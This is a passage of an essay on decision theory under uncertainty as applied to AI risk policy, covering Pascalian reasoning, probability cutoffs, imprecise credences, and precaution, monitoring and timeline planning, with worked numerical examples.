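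It is easy to laugh at fanaticism but surprisingly hard to avoid it. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. That seems an excellent trade, so he offers another on the same terms, and then another:

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life promised | Chance of getting them |
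|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds of winning, yet someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, every trade is worth taking. Under a timid theory, there is some point at which a tiny extra risk is not worth taking for a larger prize, however much larger. Under the third kind of theory, every ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Someone who believes that might pay for each of the 50,000 trades and then pay again to get the original ticket back.

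The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad choice. Besides the problem of the tickets, he points out that people who reject fanaticism must either let a tiny difference in probability outweigh any difference in the prize, or judge two gambles differently when they differ only in scale. They must also sometimes choose against their own better-informed judgment. They may prefer a gamble now while knowing that they would prefer the sure benefit if they learned how much good exists in places they can't affect, however much that was.

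These are serious objections to timidity, but they don't show that Pascal should pay the mugger. Anyone who is more certain that he should keep his wallet than that timidity is irrational can reasonably accept timidity. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about a similar choice. One is tempted to accept that insects and AI systems could outweigh humanity, while the other would rather give up the principles that imply this.

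### Ignoring tiny probabilities altogether

A simple form of timidity is to round tiny probabilities down to zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of one in ten thousand, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next day and doesn't worry about it. Nicholas Smith, a recent defender of the idea, compares it to tolerances in engineering. Nobody can cut a beam to exactly the right length, so a reasonable specification allows some error. Smith argues that a reasonable decision rule should likewise let people ignore outcomes below some probability. Bradley Monton argues that we each have only one life, and that people who maximise expected value could end up poor and close to death in pursuit of prizes they will almost certainly never get.

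The trouble with a cutoff is that people can divide a large risk into small ones. Suppose a laboratory ignores any risk below one in a thousand, and each of its releases has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. It can ignore the danger every time. After 5,000 releases, the chance that at least one of them has caused a catastrophe is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 39%

Sebo and Long give an example with the same difficulty. If a being has a one in forty chance of moral standing, and an action has a one in forty chance of harming it if it does, the chance of harming a being with moral standing is one in 1,600. Under a cutoff of one in a thousand, we might be permitted to ignore that risk. But if someone repeats the action a hundred times, with an independent one in forty risk each time, the chance rises to 2.3%. Companies run AI systems millions of times, so such repetition is normal for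 them. This difficulty doesn't undermine Sebo and Long's own argument, which relies on counting risks above the cutoff, not on ignoring those below it.

This problem can arise even in a single decision if the planner describes the outcome in too much detail. A 1% chance of catastrophe might consist of a hundred scenarios with a probability of 0.01% each. A planner who applies the cutoff to each scenario separately will ignore them all. This is another case of partition dependence, but it affects the decision rule instead of the prior.

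Petra Kosonen discusses a fix called tail discounting. The planner ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extremes, up to a fixed total probability. With a limit of 0.1%, the ten worst of the hundred scenarios might drop out, but the other ninety would still count. The planner can therefore no longer dismiss the whole risk by splitting it into less probable scenarios.

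Tail discounting doesn't help the laboratory with 5,000 releases, because each release is a separate decision with a total risk of only 0.01%. The laboratory would have to apply the cutoff to the whole series instead. Kosonen considers a similar remedy for risks that many people create or reduce together, in which they ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. But both remedies require deciding where the series or group ends. A series could be one laboratory's releases this year or every laboratory's releases this century, and a large enough series will put almost any risk above the cutoff.

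Kosonen has also shown that someone who ignores small probabilities can accept, one by one, a series of trades that leaves them certain to be worse off (a money pump). And any sharp cutoff gives strange values to risks near it. If a risk threatens eight billion lives and the cutoff is 0.1%, lowering the risk from 0.101% to 0.099% would save 160,000 lives in expectation. But a planner who ignores everything below the cutoff would value the reduction at about eight million lives, because they would count the remaining risk as zero.

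A cutoff is still useful for choosing what to think about first, since nobody has time to examine every remote danger, but it should not be used to decide what a laboratory may do thousands of times.

### Which AI outcomes are Pascalian

The published probabilities of AI catastrophe are too high for concern about it to be a Pascal's mugging, though critics sometimes call all such concern that. The lowest are around 0.1%, such as the sceptics' 0.12% for an existential catastrophe and the expert panel's 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow. The highest are in the tens of percent. The probability in Pascal's mugging was one in ten quadrillion, so even 0.08% is eight trillion times as high, and it is above every cutoff that Monton catalogued, including Buffon's. Someone who thinks the forecasts are badly wrong should argue for lower probabilities, not that these are small enough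 to ignore.

The size of the harm can make an argument Pascalian even when its subject is not. A good test is to replace the enormous number in the argument with an ordinary one and see whether the conclusion survives. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that would remove 1% of the risk of human extinction from AI. If it counts only the eight billion people alive today, and values each life at $1 million, the threshold is

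$10 billion/(0.01 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.0125%

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is thirty times that, so the programme is worth funding even without counting future generations. Someone who could justify it only by counting trillions of people who might live in other galaxies would be reasoning like the mugger, and would need to answer Beckstead and Thomas.

The probability of sentience is high enough to act on for some systems and too low for others. If a careful person gives a language model a 0.5% or 8% chance of being conscious, that is well above any reasonable cutoff for modest precautions. Microbes are an example of the second kind. Sebo has discussed what he calls Pascal's bugging, in which a minute chance that microbes are sentient, multiplied by their vast number, seems to put their welfare ahead of ours. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a similar future in which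 people work as janitors for server farms that have a 1% chance of containing a hundred trillion blissful minds. Although 1% is not tiny, nearly all of the expected value comes from the number of minds, and a planner would need good evidence for that number before giving up much.

### The size of a risk and the chance of changing it

The case for the government's programme assumes that it removes 1% of the risk. If it removes only 0.001%, the threshold for funding it rises a thousandfold, to 12.5%, and the programme is not worth funding even at the 3% chance of extinction from AI that experts gave in the 2022 tournament. An error in the assumed reduction could easily be larger than the eightfold gap between the experts' estimate and the superforecasters'.

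An argument can be Pascalian even when catastrophe is likely, because the action it recommends may be very unlikely to prevent it. Someone may be right that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still have only a one in a trillion chance of preventing it by signing a petition. Conversely, the chance of a serious fault in one company's model may be low, but the engineer who can fix it has an excellent chance of making a difference.

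Most people who work on AI risk are somewhere in between. Suppose a thousand researchers, contributing equally, lower the risk of extinction from 3% to 2.7%. Each one lowers it by three in a million, which is below Buffon's cutoff. A researcher who ignored probabilities that small would see no reason to do the work, and if all thousand reasoned the same way, they would give up the chance to save 24 million lives in expectation. This is the same problem as the 5,000 releases, but with small reductions in risk instead of small risks. Kosonen's remedy of looking at the group is more convincing here, because the researchers know who is in the group and what it is trying to do.

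The researcher still needs some evidence that the group helps. The mugger's promise is worthless partly because Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than a punishment, and the two possibilities cancel. Work on AI safety can also do harm, for example by making a dangerous system seem safe enough to release. If the thousand researchers have a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.3 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.06 points. If a small experiment raised the chance that they lower the risk to 80%, the expected reduction would triple to 0.18 points.

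## Deciding when no single probability can be defended

A planner can compare a probability with a threshold only if they can defend that probability. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can defend one for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or their own judgment, but that none of these is good enough here.

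Insurers can estimate probabilities from past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past to do the same. A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists understand the physics well enough to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. AI risk depends on technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". AI experts' judgments differed widely in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where a quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

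Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record can show whose judgment to trust. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores differ very little. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

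Those figures are so large because the test mixes rare events with ordinary ones. A few hundred nearly impossible events, tested on their own, would be enough to expose the bias, but they would have to be similar enough to AI extinction for the result to carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of models that anyone can download, because officials owe the public a justification. They don't mind researchers or companies using the forecasts. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

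### Replies to the objection

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate too, but readers will disagree about what the word means. She also argued that probabilities are useful when the reference class is unclear. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% on February 11, when some commentators still denied it would happen. Russia invaded on February 24.

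That example is better evidence for forecasting wars than for forecasting extinction. News about Russian troops gave people frequent reasons to revise their estimates, and they found out within months whether they had been right.

Hickman's other point is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that a good policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

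Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it is a rule about how to act, not evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks companies should need permission to expose the public to danger would put the burden on the companies.

### The position of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent advice depends much less on the probability of extinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations can. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to find out how to make the trials faster, and they criticise both people who expect superintelligence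 to remove such obstacles and people who treat them as permanent.

Kapoor and Narayanan regard making AI systems pursue the right goals as only one defence among many, and resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the most neglected. Their *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic biology materials and finding security faults in the computers of hospitals and power grids. These measures would help against attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. By contrast, they think keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands would gain a few months at most, because freely available models catch up so quickly.

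The case for resilience is strongest against human attackers, whose methods we partly understand. We know much less about what would make a society resilient to a superintelligence that had escaped human control. How much to spend on guarding against that danger still depends on how probable it is.

### Beliefs as ranges

Someone who can't defend a single probability may still be able to rule some out. They might be sure that the chance of a catastrophe is between one in a million and 50%. An imprecise credence represents such a belief with a range, or more exactly a set of probability assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a committee whose members all have exact credences that fit the evidence. The person firmly believes only what every member agrees on.

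Someone with imprecise credences holds a set of probability functions and updates each one by Bayes' rule. Suppose their probabilities for some harm range from 0.1% to 10%, and new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. The new range is 1% to 53%. This is wider in percentage points, but the odds at the top are still 111 times the odds at the bottom. A range from 0% to 100% would stay the same whatever the evidence, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. People with imprecise credences therefore still have to choose a prior range and defend both ends of it.

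Anthony DiGiovanni defended imprecise credences in 2025, using the example of whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. Someone who has studied the arguments on both sides may have no principled way to weigh them, and settle on a probability range of 45% to 65%. If forced to name one number, they might say 55%. DiGiovanni denies that the 55% reveals what they really believed, since being forced to answer gave them no new evidence.

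One sign of an imprecise credence is that a little extra evidence doesn't settle whether a claim is more likely true than false. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If the total rose to 40,000, someone whose credence that a pause would help had been exactly 50% should lean slightly towards thinking it would. Someone whose credence ranged from 45% to 65% would raise both ends a little and still not lean either way.

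A critic can ask why the range starts at 45% instead of 42%. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends are vague, but considers a partly arbitrary range better than a wholly arbitrary number. Critics also point out that superforecasters' exact probabilities do much better than chance, so the extra precision must contain some information. DiGiovanni replies that this success was mostly in geopolitics, and that we have no direct evidence that it extends to the far future. This reply works for the distant effects of a pause, but is weaker for next year's AI capabilities, because forecasters can check their past predictions and learn from them.

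### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact credences. He begins with an apparent counterexample, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If asked for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, most of us would find a range such as 10% to 80% more sensible than any single number.

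Elga then imagines offering someone with that range two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. The person knows about both bets in advance and will learn nothing between them.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | $5 | $5 |

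Bet A is worth taking at any probability below 60%, and bet B at any probability above 40%, so anyone with an exact credence will accept at least one of them. For the person with the range, each bet is good at some probabilities in the range and bad at others. Many rules for imprecise credences therefore allow them to refuse A and then B, giving up a guaranteed $5 that they knew about from the start.

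They could avoid this by always using the middle of their range, 45%. But then they should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

Another response is to choose a plan for both bets together. Nobody would plan to refuse both, because accepting both is better whatever the truth is. Awkwardly, someone who has refused A must then accept B because of a bet that is no longer available, even though B on its own would have been optional.

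Several philosophers think imprecise credences survive Elga's argument. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one imprecise model satisfies a weaker version of his principle. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result. The dispute matters to people who want to do good over the long run, because the claim that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other relies on imprecise credences. A forum post of July 2026, also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, uses Elga's argument to reject that claim.

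Whoever is right, a government can avoid Elga's trap by judging related measures together. Suppose one programme gains 15 if AGI arrives before 2040 and loses 10 if it doesn't, while another loses 10 if AGI arrives before 2040 and gains 15 if it doesn't. Funding both guarantees a gain of 5, but a government that considers each separately and worries about its worst outcome might fund neither.

### One case under several rules

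Suppose an AI system might cause 100 units of harm, and the probability is between 0.1% and 10% if nobody takes a precaution. That condition matters because a risk can be low only because of the precaution. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if we were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, the chance of one destroying us would be about zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the diversion.

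The precaution costs 2 and halves the harm. If the probability is p, the expected losses are

without the precaution: 100p, which is between 0.1 and 10

with the precaution: 2 + 50p, which is between 2.05 and 7

The two are equal when p is 4%, so a planner should take the precaution if their best guess is 5% but not if it is 1%. Either guess could summarise the range, since 5% is about halfway between its ends and 1% is their geometric mean.

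A planner who uses worst-case expected utility picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. Here that means taking the precaution, which has a highest expected loss of 7, compared with 10 otherwise.

Under minimax regret, an option's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus that of the best option at that probability. The planner picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Taking the precaution has its greatest regret, 1.95, when the probability is 0.1%, because the expected loss is 2.05 and doing nothing would have made it 0.1. Doing nothing has its greatest regret, 3, when the probability is 10%, because the expected loss is 10 and the precaution would have made it 7. So this planner also takes the precaution.

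| Rule | Loss or regret without the precaution | Loss or regret with the precaution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 1% | 1 | 2.5 | No precaution |
| Best guess of 5% | 5 | 4.5 | Precaution |
| Worst-case expected utility | 10 | 7 | Precaution |
| Minimax regret | 3 | 1.95 | Precaution |

Robust decision making is less formulaic. Planners test each option in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does unacceptably badly, and then try to improve it. If an expected loss above 8 is unacceptable, the precaution is acceptable across the whole range, while doing nothing fails if the probability exceeds 8%. If the limit is 3, doing nothing fails above 3% and the precaution fails above 2%. The planner has to decide how large a loss is tolerable, but then needs to know only whether the probability is above a certain level, which may be easier to settle than its exact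 value.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test is that a policy should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which amounts to judging it at the lowest probability in the range. The precaution fails this test because, at 0.1%, it costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.05. If it also prevented ordinary losses worth 2, as better hospital security might by stopping criminals who don't use AI, it would pay for itself at any probability. Nobody would then need to agree on the risk of an AI catastrophe before paying for it.

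### Where the rules fail

Under the worst-case rule, the decision depends entirely on the top of the range. If the planner lowers the top from 10% to 3%, the worst case becomes 3 without the precaution and 3.5 with it, so they reject the precaution. Anyone who can persuade the planner to include or exclude a high estimate can therefore in effect make the decision. The rule can also be very wasteful. With the top at 10%, the planner would pay up to 5 for the precaution, a hundred times what it is worth if the probability is really 0.1%.

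Minimax regret takes account of both ends of the range. In a choice between two options like these, it selects the precaution if the midpoint of the range is above the 4% threshold, and here the midpoint is 5.05%. This is the same midpoint rule that Elga criticised, derived in a different way.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the planner rejects can also change the choice among the other options. Suppose a company could release the system early, which would earn 2 but raise the possible harm to 160. The expected loss would be −1.84 at a probability of 0.1% and 14 at 10%. The early release has a maximum regret of 7, so the planner rejects it. But its low expected loss at 0.1% raises the precaution's maximum regret from 1.95 to 3.89. Doing nothing still has a maximum regret of 3, so the planner now does nothing instead of taking the precaution.

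DiGiovanni starts from a more permissive rule called maximality, which rejects an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range. It avoids both of these problems, but often leaves the planner without a single best option. Here it permits either choice, since each is better somewhere in the range. To settle the choice in favour of the precaution, evidence has to raise the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 4%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 42. To settle it against the precaution, evidence has to lower the top from 10% to 4%, which takes a ratio of only 2.7 against the harm.

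DiGiovanni suggests choosing between permitted options on other moral grounds, such as a duty to deal with wrongs that are already happening. That could help someone choose a charity, but it would not help a regulator decide what to do about a disputed risk if people also disagree about the regulator's duties.

All the rules become harder to use when precautions carry their own risks. Suppose the precaution might cause a separate harm of 100, with a probability between 0% and 5%. The precaution's worst case then rises from 7 to 12, so a worst-case planner now prefers to do nothing. A planner who had noticed only this new danger, and not the original one, would have thought the precaution absurd. A cautious planner therefore has to look for the risks of acting as carefully as the risks of waiting.

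Narayanan and Kapoor warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic interventions could make things worse. They have since given examples. Automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding security faults, and anyone could download them. Attackers and defenders could both use them, but defenders had better access to the systems they were protecting, so a rule that kept the tools from everyone might have left those systems less safe. Keeping dangerous AI models away from most people also relies on a single defence. If a cheaper way of training models let more people build them, a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more damage.

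These are plausible dangers, but they are as hard to quantify as the ones the restrictions are meant to prevent. Giving a range of estimates for both sets would be fairer than treating one as real and the other as speculation.

### Monitoring, triggers and reversible steps

A planner who can't decide between acting and waiting may be able to pay for better information. The most that information could be worth in this case is the value of knowing in advance whether the harm will come. The planner would then take the precaution only when it was needed, for an expected loss of 52p:

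| Probability of harm | Lowest expected loss without the knowledge | Expected loss with it | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 4% | 4 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| 10% | 7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The knowledge is worth most at a probability of 4%, where the two options are equally good and a guess is most likely to be wrong. A perfect warning system that cost 0.04 would be worth buying at any probability in the range, so people whose estimates differed a hundredfold could agree to buy it.

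Real warning systems miss some dangers and raise false alarms. Suppose one costs 0.5, detects 80% of harms in time, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where no harm is coming. If the planner takes the precaution only after an alarm, the expected loss is

0.5 + 52 × 0.8p + 100 × 0.2p + 2 × 0.05(1 − p) = 0.6 + 61.5p

| Strategy | Loss at 0.1% | Loss at 1% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
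| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Take the precaution now | 2.05 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Monitor, and act on an alarm | 0.66 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 6.75 |

Monitoring has the lowest worst case, and its greatest regret is only 0.56. It also beats acting now for a planner whose best guess is 5%, though one whose best guess is 1% would still rather do nothing. Monitoring loses its advantage if the alarm comes too late for the precaution to work properly. If the precaution then removed only a quarter of the harm, the worst case for monitoring would rise to 8.75, and a planner guarding against the worst case should act immediately.

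A trigger is an advance agreement about which evidence will lead to which action. It is useful when people expect to disagree about what the evidence means. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning that AI might start to improve itself. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A government could announce now that if reviewers start accepting such papers, developers will have to let outsiders test their most capable models before using them. People who think self-improvement is close would welcome the rule, and people who think it is far off could accept it because they expect it to impose no burden for years.

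Planners can also choose precautions that they can stop. The precaution might cost 0.5 a quarter instead of 2 at the start. If evidence in the first quarter then brought the whole range well below the threshold, planners could drop it after spending 0.5. But a measure that looks reversible can be hard to undo. For example, it took court rulings and executive action to undo the American government's restrictions on exporting encryption software. An expiry date would make a rule lapse unless officials could justify renewing it.

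For people with imprecise credences, more information isn't always better, because it can widen the range of probabilities they hold, an effect philosophers call dilation. The philosopher Roger White imagines a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the claim is true writes the true statement, either the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They paint the coin so that you can't tell which side is which, then toss it. Before looking, you give heads a probability of 50%. Then you see that the claim is face up. The coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads should now match your credence in the claim, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The same thing happens if you see the denial.

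Suppose you can win $15 on heads or lose $10 on tails. Before looking, the bet has an expected value of $2.50. After looking, its worst-case expected value is a loss of $10, so a worst-case planner refuses it whichever statement they see, and would have done better not to look. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject imprecise credences. Others reply that we should expect this from a committee whose members disagree about the claim, because each member learns something different from the same toss. A planner should work out how they would respond to each possible result before running a test.

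### Planning across a wide range of dates

Very powerful AI could arrive at many possible dates, each of which calls for different preparations. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should lead most of us to spread our probability widely over these dates. Ord considers AI transformative if it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median date for such AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years to arrive.

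Even people known for expecting advanced AI soon spread their probability over many years. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks implies a 28% chance that it arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most probable period, would ignore 65% of his distribution.

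Ord warns ministers against picking whichever credible arrival date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't ignore the risk just because the experts also think it might not erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it may not clear until the AI has nearly arrived, when only crude responses will be possible.

A wide distribution still gives any particular outcome a single probability, whereas an imprecise credence gives it a range. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone with an imprecise credence might say 10% to 40% instead, and the book would then keep 60% to 90% of its value.

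The difference often doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the book would do twice as much good as a short project that is certain to finish in time. The book is the better choice as long as the chance of AI arriving within five years is below 50%, so anyone whose estimate is between 10% and 40% should write it. Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable. He guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

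A funder can divide the money between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival. If each doubling of a programme's budget adds the same benefit, the best split matches the probabilities. With Ord's estimate, 20% of the money would go to preparing for arrival within five years and 80% to preparing for later arrival. If that benefit would matter twice as much with early arrival, because the world would be less prepared, the early share rises to a third, even though the chance of early arrival is still 20%.

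With a range from 10% to 40% and equal benefits in both cases, the early share could be anywhere in that range. A worst-case planner who thought early arrival was more dangerous would choose 40%. Ord thinks most governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may be neglecting work such as training students or founding research fields, which could be very valuable if AI takes another decade or more.
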